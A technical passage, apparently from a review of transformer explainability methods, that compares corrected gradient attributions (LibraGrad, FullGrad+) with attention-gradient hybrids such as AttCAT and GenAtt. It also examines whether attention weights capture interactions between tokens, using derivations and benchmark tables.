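The sum of input-times-gradient over all inputs measures how the output responds when every input grows by the same small percentage. For a linear function, a 1 percent increase in the inputs raises the output by 1 percent, and the attributions sum to the output.

For the product $x_1 x_2$, the same increase raises the output by about 2 percent, which is why its attributions in the earlier example summed to twice the output. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ holds $x_2$ fixed, so the attribution of $x_1$ is the whole product. The attribution of $x_2$ is also the whole product, for the same reason.

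Parts of a transformer other than attention also multiply quantities that depend on the input. Self-gated feed-forward networks send a token through two parallel branches and multiply the results. Common activation functions such as SiLU multiply their input by a gate, a number that also depends on the input. At an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.731, but input-times-gradient gives 0.928. For a product, the input-times-gradient total is exactly double the output only if both factors meet the completeness condition. The softmax doesn't meet it, so the error in attention varies.

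Layer normalization has the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. If every entry grows by 1 percent, so does the standard deviation, and the result stays the same. The attributions therefore sum to zero, except for a small remainder from the constant that keeps the division stable.

Take a token with the vector $(3, 2, 1)$. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.816, so the first normalized entry is $1/0.816 = 1.225$. These are the attributions for that entry:

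| Backward pass | From 3 | From 2 | From 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.612 | −0.816 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | 2.449 | −0.816 | −0.408 | 1.225 |

This strongly affects scores like CAT, which sum input-times-gradient over the entries of a token's vector. Vision transformers such as ViT normalize each token just before attention. The part of the score that comes through this normalization sums to almost zero, so the token gets almost no credit for what it contributes through the next attention step. The rest of its score comes through the skip connection.

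Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy for a misleading gradient, doesn't solve the problem here. Along a straight line from the zero vector to the token, the normalized vector jumps to its final value at the start and stays there. An estimate with a fixed number of steps misses the jump, and Mehri and colleagues prove that this estimate goes to zero as the small constant does. On 100 ImageNet images, the attributions from Integrated Gradients missed the output by an average of 6.2 logits, compared with 8.3 for input-times-gradient.

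### The repairs

LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone, so the model's predictions don't change. It alters only how derivatives flow back through four kinds of component:

- In attention, it holds the attention weights constant, so the gradient follows only the value path.
- In gated activations, it holds the gate constant.
- In layer normalization, it holds the standard deviation constant.
- In self-gated products, it keeps both branches but halves the gradient of each.

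Halving works when both factors meet the completeness condition. On $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives each input 0.5, which correctly sums to 1. When one factor doesn't meet the condition, as with the softmax, Mehri and colleagues cut the gradient through that factor by holding it constant, and keep the gradient through the other. This takes a single command in standard software. The corrected pass takes no more computation than an ordinary one, whereas Integrated Gradients needed 50 steps in their tests.

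With all four repairs, FullGrad's attributions matched the output to the reported precision on all seven models tested. Without the repairs, the attributions were off by 11.0 logits on average.

Mehri and colleagues describe the corrected gradient as replacing the model, separately for each input, with a linear one that gives the same output on that input. The corrected gradient is no longer a derivative of the model, since a tangent line would need an offset to match the output. At an input of 1, SiLU's tangent has a slope of 0.928 and an offset of −0.197, which gradient methods ignore. The corrected version has a slope of 0.731 and no offset, so the slope times the input gives the whole output and leaves no remainder to distribute.

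But many linear models give the right output on a single input. Mehri and colleagues' theorem allows a self-gated product to be split 90 to 10, which would satisfy completeness as well as an even split. Completeness therefore can't show that LibraGrad divides the credit correctly among the inputs.

Holding the attention weights constant also removes the real influence a word can have through those weights. Suppose word A changes the query of [CLS] so that [CLS] attends to word B instead of word C, and A's content never reaches the prediction along the value path. Removing A could reverse the prediction, but the corrected gradient gives A a score of zero.

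### Which repair matters most

Mehri and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time on EVA2-S, a vision transformer with self-gated products. To evaluate each version, they deleted the highest-scoring patches first and subtracted the area under the accuracy curve from 100, so higher is better. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with every repair and 48.0 with none.

The score fell to 49.9 without the layer normalization repair, to 65.2 without the attention repair, and to 67.0 without the self-gating repair. The activation repair made almost no difference (71.6 without it), which Mehri and colleagues attribute to gates that are usually close to fully open or shut. Omitting the bias terms also made little difference (71.5).

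They conclude that layer normalization is the most important fault. It is for this test, but its importance depends on the attention repair. The following scores all include the activation and self-gating repairs:

| | Ordinary normalization | Corrected normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| Corrected attention | 49.9 | 71.7 |

Correcting normalization adds 21.8 points if attention is corrected too, but only 4.0 if it isn't. Correcting attention alone makes the map much worse. It isn't obvious why, but the faults evidently partly offset each other. The table also shows that the other two repairs together raise the score from 48.0 to 61.2, which is more than their individual results suggest.

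The repairs rank differently in the segmentation test, where the full method's average precision of 79.4 fell to 71.1 without the self-gating repair, 72.1 without the normalization repair and 72.2 without the attention repair. All these results come from a single model, and many transformers have no self-gated products.

### Scores before and after correction

The pure gradient method that Mehri and colleagues recommend is FullGrad+, which Mehri and three co-authors had proposed earlier in 2024. It computes input-times-gradient for the token vectors entering every layer, adds these scores up over the layers, and adds the contributions of the biases:

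$$\text{FullGrad+} = \sum_{\ell} x_\ell \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} + \sum_b b \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial b}.$$

They compared it with other methods on seven large vision models, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the same deletion test. Where a model allowed it, they removed patches from the input instead of painting them black, because a black square still gives the model input. The scores are averages over the models.

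| Method | Uses attention weights | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | no | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ | no | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| AttCAT | yes | 43.4 | 63.5 |
| GenAtt | yes | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| TokenTM | yes | 49.8 | 51.7 |

Random scores average 25.4. The averages for GenAtt and TokenTM omit SigLIP-L because it has no [CLS] token. On the other six models, corrected FullGrad+ averages 62.6 and corrected AttCAT 61.2, both still about ten points above corrected GenAtt.

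The three hybrids outperform both pure gradient methods with the ordinary gradient, but FullGrad+ ranks first with the corrected one. We would expect this if the hybrids had been compensating for a fault in the ordinary gradient.

GenAtt gains only 2.8 points from the correction, while FullGrad+ gains 23.6, probably because the methods multiply by the gradient at different points. FullGrad+ and AttCAT multiply it by a token vector that is about to be normalized, so the cancellation affects them directly. GenAtt multiplies it by the attention weights, after that normalization, so it avoids the worst of the problem. This may explain why GenAtt did so well among the uncorrected methods.

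Completeness justifies the repairs to the gradient, but it accounts for only part of the success. Corrected input-times-gradient satisfies completeness except for the biases, yet it scores 45.1, still below ordinary GenAtt. FullGrad+ adds almost 20 points by summing over layers, which breaks completeness because the sum counts much of the output once per layer.

On ViT-L, averaging the gradient along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, lowered the score of FullGrad+ from 45.1 to 42.1 and that of AttCAT from 44.8 to 43.2. Using the corrected gradient instead raised the scores to 62.4 and 61.3.

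Mehri and colleagues later added a test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. The correction raised FullGrad+ from between 44.5 and 61.0 to above 90 on a check of whether removing the parts that the map marks as unimportant leaves the prediction intact, and on related checks. They didn't test any hybrid, so the results support the repairs but not the claim that attention is unnecessary.

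### AttCAT against FullGrad+

Comparing these two methods gives the most direct evidence on that claim. Both compute input-times-gradient for the token vectors in every layer and add the results. AttCAT also multiplies them by attention weights, while FullGrad+ adds the biases. Since the biases contributed only 0.2 points in the ablation, most of the difference between their scores should come from attention.

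Multiplying by attention weights improved results by 2.8 points before the correction and worsened them by 0.7 points after it. The second difference is close to a tie, although corrected FullGrad+ was ahead on every model except SigLIP-L. On average, attention weights seem to help only when the gradient is distorted. Attention still affects the explanation after the correction, because the gradient passes through the attention weights along the value path, but multiplying by them again appears unnecessary.

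The comparison has two weaknesses. The bias ablation used the corrected gradient on one model, so biases might matter more elsewhere. It is also unclear which version of AttCAT the experiment tested. The appendix to *LibraGrad* describes the method only in words, as input-times-gradient at each layer weighted by the attention of the corresponding heads, and doesn't specify which attention weights are used for each token. AttCAT produced a score for SigLIP-L, which has no [CLS] token, so on that model at least, the weights can't have been the attention from [CLS] to the patches. Using the [CLS] weights on the other models might have improved or worsened AttCAT's results.

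### Two earlier ways to propagate through attention

Ali and colleagues had already made two of LibraGrad's central repairs in *XAI for Transformers*. Their method, which others call conservative propagation, is a form of relevance propagation meant to preserve total relevance. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the method holds the attention matrix and the normalization statistics fixed and propagates relevance only through the value path. LibraGrad adds rules for gates and self-gated products, and applies the corrected gradient to any gradient-based method, including the hybrids.

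By contrast, AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, so a token can get credit for helping to set the attention weights.

In the deletion tests by Mehri and colleagues, AttnLRP averaged 44.9 and conservative propagation 39.8. Corrected FullGrad+ did far better than both, but it adds up scores from every layer, whereas relevance propagation normally reports only what reaches the input. Corrected input-times-gradient is a fairer comparison because it also scores only the input, and its score of 45.1 is practically the same as AttnLRP's.

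So the experiment doesn't show that cutting the query-key route is better than giving it a suitable rule. AttnLRP even did better than conservative propagation, although the two methods differ in more than how they treat attention.

Conservative propagation also failed to do what it was designed for, which is to make the attributions sum to the model's output. The sums were off by 216 logits on average, and by 1,233 on EVA2-S. The error may be larger on EVA2-S because the method's attention and normalization rules don't cover that model's self-gated products, so the double-counting could build up from layer to layer.

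### Value-path routing against the full gradient

*Playing the Network Backward* provides a more controlled test of whether to cut the query-key route. It describes a backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output to the input, one tracing evidence for the prediction and the other evidence against it. An attribution map records where their paths end. Different rules for choosing the next step reproduce ordinary gradients and several forms of relevance propagation.

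The method holds the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed and also keeps the normalization statistics constant, so the players can affect an attention layer's output only through the value path. The paper describes the result as an explanation of the network given the attention pattern that occurred.

The researchers tested this on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet images and human-drawn outlines. They mainly measured the share of the attribution that falls inside the labelled object, which was 0.711 with value-path routing and 0.624 with the full gradient through the attention block. This supports the attention repair independently of LibraGrad's own experiments. However, the test used the settings that gave the tuned method its best localization, which may have favoured value-path routing.

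The broader comparison shows how much the results of localization and deletion tests can differ. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, limited here to the first 20 percent of removals.

| Method | Share inside object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| GenAtt | 0.533 | 7.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.615 | 7.60 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
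| Value-path routing, default settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Value-path routing, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 |

Neither hybrid comes first on either measure, which fits the view that multiplying by attention is unnecessary. However, AttnLRP does best on pixel flipping, and it keeps the query-key route. Value-path routing leads on localization, but only after the researchers chose settings that concentrate the map on fewer patches. At its default settings, it does slightly worse than GenAtt, which has nothing to tune.

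Other recent methods also avoid multiplying attention by gradients. *DAVE* (2026) decomposes the gradient of a vision transformer with respect to its input, also holding the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient with respect to the attention maps, as GenAtt does, but uses that gradient as the explanation without multiplying it by the weights.

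### The reply open to defenders of hybrids

One argument for hybrids is that GenAtt needs only the attention maps and their ordinary gradients, while LibraGrad needs a rule for each type of layer. To apply LibraGrad to a new kind of normalization or gating, someone would have to decide which part to hold constant. The supplement to *LeGrad* makes a similar case for gradients, which need no layer-specific rules.

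Mehri and colleagues answer that LibraGrad can use the ordinary gradient wherever it has no rule, while relevance propagation can't run without one. But their ablation suggests that this fallback can do a lot of harm. On EVA2-S, leaving only layer normalization uncorrected lowered the score by 21.8 points and produced a worse map than leaving both layer normalization and attention uncorrected. Someone applying LibraGrad to an unfamiliar architecture should check that the attributions add up to the output, because correcting most of the operations may give a worse map than correcting fewer.

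Hybrids don't work on every architecture. GenAtt as published takes its scores from the [CLS] row, so it doesn't cover a model like SigLIP-L that averages over patches. No hybrid can run on MLP-Mixer, because this image classifier has no attention. The correction improved gradient maps on MLP-Mixer too, which Mehri and colleagues take as evidence that the underlying problem is the unbalanced gradient rather than attention.

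The segmentation test provides a better argument for keeping attention weights. Corrected GenAtt had higher average precision than corrected FullGrad+ on CLIP-H (76.2 against 71.5), DeiT3-H (76.5 against 65.1) and FlexiViT-L. Even without the correction, GenAtt scored 66.2 on DeiT3-H, slightly above corrected FullGrad+. A user who wants a map that covers the object would do better with GenAtt on those models.

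These results count against FullGrad+ more than against pure gradients. HiResCAM uses input-times-gradient from the last layer only. After correction, it scored 76.3 on DeiT3-H, about the same as GenAtt, and 81.6 on FlexiViT-L, where GenAtt scored 79.4. Corrected GenAtt clearly beat every corrected method without attention weights only on CLIP-H, where the best of those methods scored 73.3. On the deletion test, corrected FullGrad+ beat corrected GenAtt on all six models that both can explain.

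Backward passes that hold parts of the model constant also call for caution. *Playing the Network Backward* replaced a trained ViT's weights with random ones and measured how much each method's maps changed. The default value-path maps changed least, keeping a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. A map that stays this similar without the learned weights must partly reflect the image or the architecture. The paper didn't run this check on LibraGrad, which has different rules for linear layers, so LibraGrad may or may not share the weakness.

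Finally, the evidence against hybrids comes from images, while Qiang and colleagues designed AttCAT for text. The *LibraGrad* project page has a notebook that applies the correction to Llama 3, a language model, but the published scores are all for vision models. Those experiments don't test whether corrected FullGrad+ would also catch up with AttCAT on BERT.

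## Does multiplying by attention capture interactions between tokens?

The main theoretical argument for hybrids, made by Qiang and colleagues, is that a gradient scores each token independently, and multiplying by attention adds information about how tokens affect one another. We can check this argument with a definition and a few small examples, without using deletion scores.

### What counts as an interaction

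Two words interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as "not" changes the effect of "bad". *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* defines feature interactions in much the same way, as a dependence on context through which features jointly affect a prediction. For a smooth function $f$, the mathematical version is the mixed second derivative,

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j},$$

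which measures how the slope in $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ changes. If it is zero everywhere, $f$ splits into a part without $x_i$ and a part without $x_j$, and the two inputs don't interact.

For words that are either present or absent, the equivalent is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither. Suppose a sentiment score is 0 for "this movie was", −2 with "bad" added, −0.5 with "not" added and 1 with "not bad" added. The interaction is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5.

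If $y = x_1 x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it changes whenever $x_2$ does. Qiang and colleagues are right that gradient methods produce a separate derivative for each feature, but each derivative still depends on the other features, so the gradient responds to interactions.

It can't show which pair produced them, though. Compare two functions at the point where all four inputs equal 1:

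$$f = x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4, \qquad g = x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_4.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 2, and every derivative is 1, so input-times-gradient gives every input a score of 1 in both functions, even though $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$ in $f$ and with $x_3$ in $g$. The mixed derivative for $x_1$ and $x_2$ captures this difference, since it is 1 in $f$ and 0 in $g$. To add what the gradient lacks, attention weights have to supply this information about pairs.

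Part of the disagreement is about the word "interaction". Qiang and colleagues describe each layer as adding to a token the sum of its "interactions" with all the others, meaning whatever the token takes in through attention. Chefer and colleagues also describe attention maps as interactions between tokens. But a token can take in information from others without interacting with them in the sense defined above. For example, an average mixes its inputs, but all its mixed derivatives are zero.

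### One attention layer by hand

The example and the derivations in this part are our own. Suppose [CLS] reads from three tokens through one attention head, and the class score is a linear function of what it reads:

$$y = \sum_j a_j r_j, \qquad r_j = w \cdot v_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the token's value vector and $w$ is the readout. Let the weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let the readouts of the values be 1, 2 and 6. If we hold the attention weights fixed, each token contributes exactly 0.6 to a total of 1.8.

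Input-times-gradient gives $a_j r_j$ whether the input is the value vector $v_j$ or the attention weight $a_j$. The derivative with respect to $v_j$ is $a_j w$, and its product with $v_j$ is $a_j r_j$. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $r_j$, which gives the same product when multiplied by $a_j$. Multiplying either product by the attention weight gives $a_j^2 r_j$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
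|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Readout of the value | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution with attention fixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input-times-gradient on the values | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input-times-gradient on the attention weights | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Either result multiplied by attention again | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the first token's score is six times the third's, although all three tokens contribute equally. The extra factor can't be capturing an interaction, because with fixed attention the output is a plain sum over tokens, with no interactions between them.

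The repetition is less exact in AttCAT. It multiplies a layer's output vectors by the attention weights inside that layer, while the gradient at those vectors passes through the layers above. The score therefore combines one layer's weights with those of later layers, and is close to the squared weights in the example only when the layers attend to similar tokens. Such repetition may explain why attention slightly lowered the average score once Mehri and colleagues corrected the gradient.

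GenAtt's product is the second of the two exact calculations, so in this example it gives 0.6 for every token. GenAtt departs from the exact answer when it sets negative products to zero and when it carries scores through the layers. Suppose token $b$ reaches [CLS] through token $a$. The gradient for the first-layer link from $b$ to $a$ already contains the second-layer attention weight from [CLS] to $a$. GenAtt then multiplies by the second-layer entry, which contains the same weight. As shown earlier, these two-step terms are often small, so the repetition may have little effect in practice.

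Real attention weights also depend on the input. If we delete a token and let the softmax redistribute its weight to the others, the three tokens no longer have equal effects. Deleting the first raises the output from 1.8 to 3.0, because [CLS] then attends more to tokens with stronger evidence. Deleting the second lowers the output by 0.09, and deleting the third lowers it by 0.47. The equal scores are therefore correct only for an explanation that treats the attention weights as fixed. Multiplying by attention again doesn't help either, since it ranks the three tokens in exactly the reverse of the order that deletion gives.

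### Where attention weights do appear in an interaction

Once the attention weights can change, tokens in the same head do interact. Let $s_j$ be the match between the [CLS] query and token $j$'s key before the softmax. Keep the query fixed, and vary each token along one direction, writing $s_j'$ and $r_j'$ for the rates at which its match and its readout change. For two different tokens,

$$\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} = -a_i a_j \big[\, s_i' r_j' + s_j' r_i' + s_i' s_j' (r_i + r_j - 2y) \,\big].$$

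Both attention weights multiply the whole expression, so if either is close to zero, small changes to the two tokens hardly interact in this head. This is the best formal support we can find for the idea that attention carries information about interactions.

The support is limited because the relevant factor is the product of two tokens' weights, whereas AttCAT multiplies by the weight of one. The expression in brackets can be large, zero, positive or negative, and the attention weights alone don't determine it. The formula also covers only the computation inside a head. After [CLS] attends equally to two tokens, the feed-forward network might add their contributions or multiply them, and the attention map would be the same either way.

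The mixed derivative can also be small when the interaction is large. Suppose a head has only two tokens, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and each has a readout of 5. Removing either token leaves the output at 5, because all the attention moves to the other. Removing both reduces it to 0. The interaction over the whole change is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5, but the product of the weights is about 0.01. This can happen when two words repeat the same evidence.

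### What AttCAT and GenAtt can express

AttCAT gives each token one score, so its six scores for "I do not like this movie" can't capture how strongly each of the 15 pairs of words interacts. The scores of 0.72 for "not" and −0.37 for "like" are consistent with a model in which "not" reverses the effect of "like", but also with one that adds the separate effects of a negative word and a positive word.

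Qiang and colleagues set out to score each token separately, so AttCAT's lack of scores for pairs isn't itself a fault. But their experiments can't confirm the claim about interactions, because they all rank single tokens and none tests whether two tokens have a joint effect. A hybrid could do better in these experiments because attention improves the ranking of single tokens, even if it captures no interactions.

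GenAtt keeps more information because it builds a matrix with an entry for every ordered pair of tokens. Each entry records routing, meaning how much of the class-relevant content at one position came from another. In the fixed-attention example, the [CLS] row has three nonzero entries even though no tokens interact. If a feed-forward network later combined two words into a joint effect, GenAtt might still record only that [CLS] had received information from each of them.

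The matrix also depends on direction, because one token can attend to another without the reverse being true, whereas an interaction is symmetric, since the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter for smooth functions. For classification, Chefer and colleagues use only the [CLS] row, so the user again gets one number per token.

### A gradient that already contains attention

CDAM, short for class-discriminative attention maps, shows that a method can include attention weights without multiplying by them. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, compute input-times-gradient for the tokens that enter a vision transformer's last attention layer:

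$$S_i = \sum_k T_{ik} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial T_{ik}},$$

where $T_{ik}$ is the $k$th number in token $i$'s vector. They take the gradient after layer normalization, which worked far better than taking it before. This fits the cancellation in layer normalization that Mehri and colleagues described.

In a plot covering 200 images, patches with zero attention from [CLS] also had zero CDAM scores. To explain this, Brocki and colleagues split the gradient into two terms. One follows the value path and is proportional to the patch's attention weight, and the other comes from the change in the attention weights. They argue that the second term must vanish, but admit they have no theoretical reason why it should.

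It doesn't need to vanish. The derivative of a softmax with respect to one of its inputs contains the corresponding weight, so the second term is proportional to attention too. For an ordinary patch in a single head whose keys and values have no constant terms, our own calculation gives

$$S_i = a_i \big[\, r_i + s_i (r_i - \bar r) \,\big], \qquad \bar r = \sum_m a_m r_m,$$

where $r_i$ is now the value's effect on the class score according to the gradient. A patch with no attention therefore gets no score, as Brocki and colleagues observed. But the part of the score that comes from changing the attention weights remains, so CDAM isn't simply attention multiplied by the relevance of the value, which is how they interpret it.

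They tested CDAM on two sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring pixels in order of their scores. The faithfulness columns give the area between the curves for blurring the lowest-scoring pixels first and the highest-scoring pixels first. Class sensitivity measures how much that area shrinks when the map explains the wrong one of two objects in the photograph. Higher is better in every column.

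| Method | Faithfulness, several objects | Faithfulness, random images | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAM | 632 | 623 | 739 |
| CDAM averaged over noisy copies | 827 | 890 | 823 |
| GenAtt | 643 | 957 | 293 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 393 | 771 | 0 |
| Input-times-gradient on the input | 439 | 465 | 433 |

CDAM is much more sensitive to the class than GenAtt, even without a separate attention factor, but it isn't consistently more faithful. On random images, GenAtt did best, and plain CDAM did worse than attention alone. Brocki and colleagues recommend the noisy average when faithfulness matters most, but it needs 50 backward passes. CDAM explains only the last block and the classifier, so these results don't isolate the effect of an explicit attention factor.

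*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mathematically derives gradient explanations for a network with a single layer of multi-head attention and concludes that gradient and perturbation methods give more insight than attention weights by themselves. This conclusion is about attention used alone, so it doesn't settle whether multiplying a gradient by attention improves the explanation.

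### Measuring interactions with second derivatives

Integrated Hessians measures interactions directly. A Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of a function. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from Integrated Gradients. The score it gives a feature is itself a function of all the features, so they apply Integrated Gradients to that score a second time. For two different features, with $x'$ again as the reference input, the result is

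$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta.$$

The values $\Gamma_{ij}$ form a symmetric matrix whose entries sum to the change in output between the reference and the input. In the 2021 published version, Janizek and colleagues describe the method as detecting how far the combined effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

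Averaging second derivatives along a line matters because the second derivative at the input can be zero even when features interact. The Integrated Hessians paper gives the example of a network that computes exclusive or, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With a reference where both are off, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores to the two low-output cases. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction when both features are on, which pulls the output back down. The network is flat at all four data points, so second derivatives taken only there miss this interaction.

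Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entries main effects, meaning what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions. But for $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a reference of zero, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$, $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ all equal 0.25. Half of the output therefore goes to main effects, even though neither feature does anything alone. The method correctly detects that the pair interacts, but it doesn't cleanly separate joint effects from individual ones.

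Another difficulty is that a network of rectifiers is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace the rectifiers with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, without retraining the model. BERT does not need this replacement because its activation, GELU, is already smooth.

Unlike the hybrids, Integrated Hessians has been tested on known interactions. Janizek and colleagues generated data with 10 random features and a label that summed 20 pairwise terms, then trained a network whose predictions correlated with the label above 0.99. They removed the interactions each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error grew. In the preprint's text, they claim that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five kinds of interaction they tried. However, in the caption of the one result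 plotted there, they except an estimate of the Shapley Interaction Index, which extends Shapley values to interactions. That estimate needed far more computation, and would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features.

They also trained DistilBERT on film reviews and applied the method to it. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified the same sentence as negative and showed mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, several negative adjectives had positive interactions with one another, because each one matters less when the others are present.

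AttCAT's six numbers couldn't represent these kinds of relations. But the text examples are only illustrations, with no known right answer to check them against. A model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs provides better outside support. There, the method found a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin that agreed with separate data.

### Attributing the prediction to attention links

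Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, also set out to explain interactions, but they use first derivatives. They treat a layer's attention weights as the input, start from a reference in which every weight is zero, and average the gradient on the way up to the actual weights:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y(tA)}{\partial A} \, dt.$$

The result is a matrix for each head, with a score for every link between tokens. In practice they use 20 steps. With a single step, taken at the actual weights, the formula becomes GenAtt's product before rectification. Averaging makes the score less vulnerable to saturation, but the intermediate points are artificial because their weights sum to less than 1, which never happens with a softmax.

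Each score estimates what one link contributes, not a mixed second derivative between two tokens. In our fixed-attention example, each link scores 0.6 although no tokens interact. A high score therefore shows that the model used the link, but not whether the two words had a joint effect.

Attribution was a much better measure of which links matter than attention weights were. In one BERT head, the separator token [SEP] received large attention weights but very little attribution. In one pair of sentences that BERT classified as contradictory, most of the attribution went to links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

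Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer drastically reduced accuracy, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97 percent. I'm cautious about the second figure because Hao and colleagues scored the heads by their effect on the correct label, so the selection may have helped steer the model towards the right answer. The unpruned models scored below 93 percent on every class the paper lists.

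A fairer test used 200 held-out examples to choose which heads to keep. When only 10 percent of the heads remained, accuracy on MNLI was about 60 percent with this method and about 40 percent with an older score that multiplies attention by its gradient at a single point. Hao and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive overall, so averaging along the path probably helps mainly when most heads are removed.

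Hao and colleagues also used strong links to build attacks. Inserting "with" and "math" into the second sentence of MNLI examples reduced accuracy on the entailment class from 82.87 to 0.80 percent. This shows that the method can find words that strongly influence BERT. It is weaker evidence of interaction, because the researchers inserted the words of each pattern together and report no comparison with inserting them separately. They did find that the effect depended on the words' order and position, which suggests that context played some part.

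### Attention as a guide to context

A weaker form of Qiang and colleagues' claim is easier to defend. They also describe attention as capturing a token's context, because it sets the token's importance relative to all the others. On that reading, the attention factor expresses a rough prior expectation that tokens receiving more attention have more opportunity to affect the prediction in combination with others. The product $a_i a_j$ in the mixed derivative gives this expectation some support, and including the attention factor could improve a ranking of single tokens.

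Multiplying by attention doesn't guarantee that a score captures interactions between tokens. The [SEP] token can attract a lot of attention and contribute little, and two words that provide the same evidence can interact strongly even when one of them has almost no attention weight. AttCAT's deletion results can support the attention factor as a useful heuristic, but they don't show that AttCAT's scores measure interaction.

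One can test more directly whether "not" and "like" interact in a particular sentence. Running the model on the full sentence, with "not" removed, with "like" removed, and with both removed gives the four outputs needed for the calculation at the start of this section. Testing every pair this way takes about 5,000 runs for a text of 100 tokens.

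## Which ingredient produces the gain

AttCAT and GenAtt both add gradients to attention and combine scores from every layer. GenAtt also discards negative scores, while AttCAT keeps them. If either method beats attention alone on a deletion test, any of these choices could be responsible, so the result by itself doesn't show that multiplying attention by gradients helps. Ablations can separate the choices by removing one part of a method and repeating the test.

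### Attention

CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights. The two methods use the same token vectors, gradients and layers, and both keep negative scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of the attention weights. Qiang and colleagues tested both on BERT by removing the highest-scoring tokens first.

| Dataset | AOPC, CAT | AOPC, AttCAT | Gain in AOPC | Log-odds, CAT | Log-odds, AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
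| QQP | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.005 | 0.121 | 0.073 |
| MNLI | 0.157 | 0.164 | 0.007 | 0.121 | 0.008 |
| SST2 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.019 | −1.115 | −1.319 |
| Amazon | 0.409 | 0.457 | 0.048 | −2.157 | −2.332 |
| Yelp | 0.421 | 0.473 | 0.052 | −2.587 | −3.169 |
| IMDB | 0.406 | 0.528 | 0.122 | −3.052 | −3.671 |

Adding attention weights to CAT improved all 12 results. AttCAT's lead in AOPC depends on the attention weights, because CAT alone scored below the best outside baseline on every dataset. On log-odds, CAT alone already beat the outside baselines on the four sentiment datasets.

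The gain in AOPC is much larger for reviews than for short texts, so text length might explain the difference. QQP's question pairs average about 22 tokens, MNLI's sentence pairs about 30, and SST2's texts between 10 and 20, depending on the version of the dataset. Amazon, Yelp and IMDB contain whole reviews. A long review has many tokens that hardly affect the prediction, and their CAT scores may be mostly noise. Attention could move those tokens down the ranking, which would probably help less in a short text because it has few of them.

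This is only a conjecture, and the figures fit it loosely. SST2 has the shortest texts but gains more than QQP or MNLI, and slightly more than Amazon on log-odds. Deletion also has little effect on the two sentence-pair tasks, which leaves less room for improvement. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the relative gains in AOPC follow the same order, from 4 percent on QQP to 30 percent on IMDB.

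Han and colleagues' rerun is a bigger problem for the conjecture. The table shows how much AOPC changed when they added attention to CAT.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | +0.009 | +0.011 | −0.007 | −0.022 | +0.006 |
| AG News | +0.016 | +0.001 | −0.003 | +0.002 | +0.008 |
| Amazon | +0.045 | +0.011 | −0.013 | +0.036 | −0.001 |
| Yelp | +0.030 | +0.042 | −0.010 | +0.009 | +0.024 |
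| IMDB | +0.012 | +0.013 | −0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

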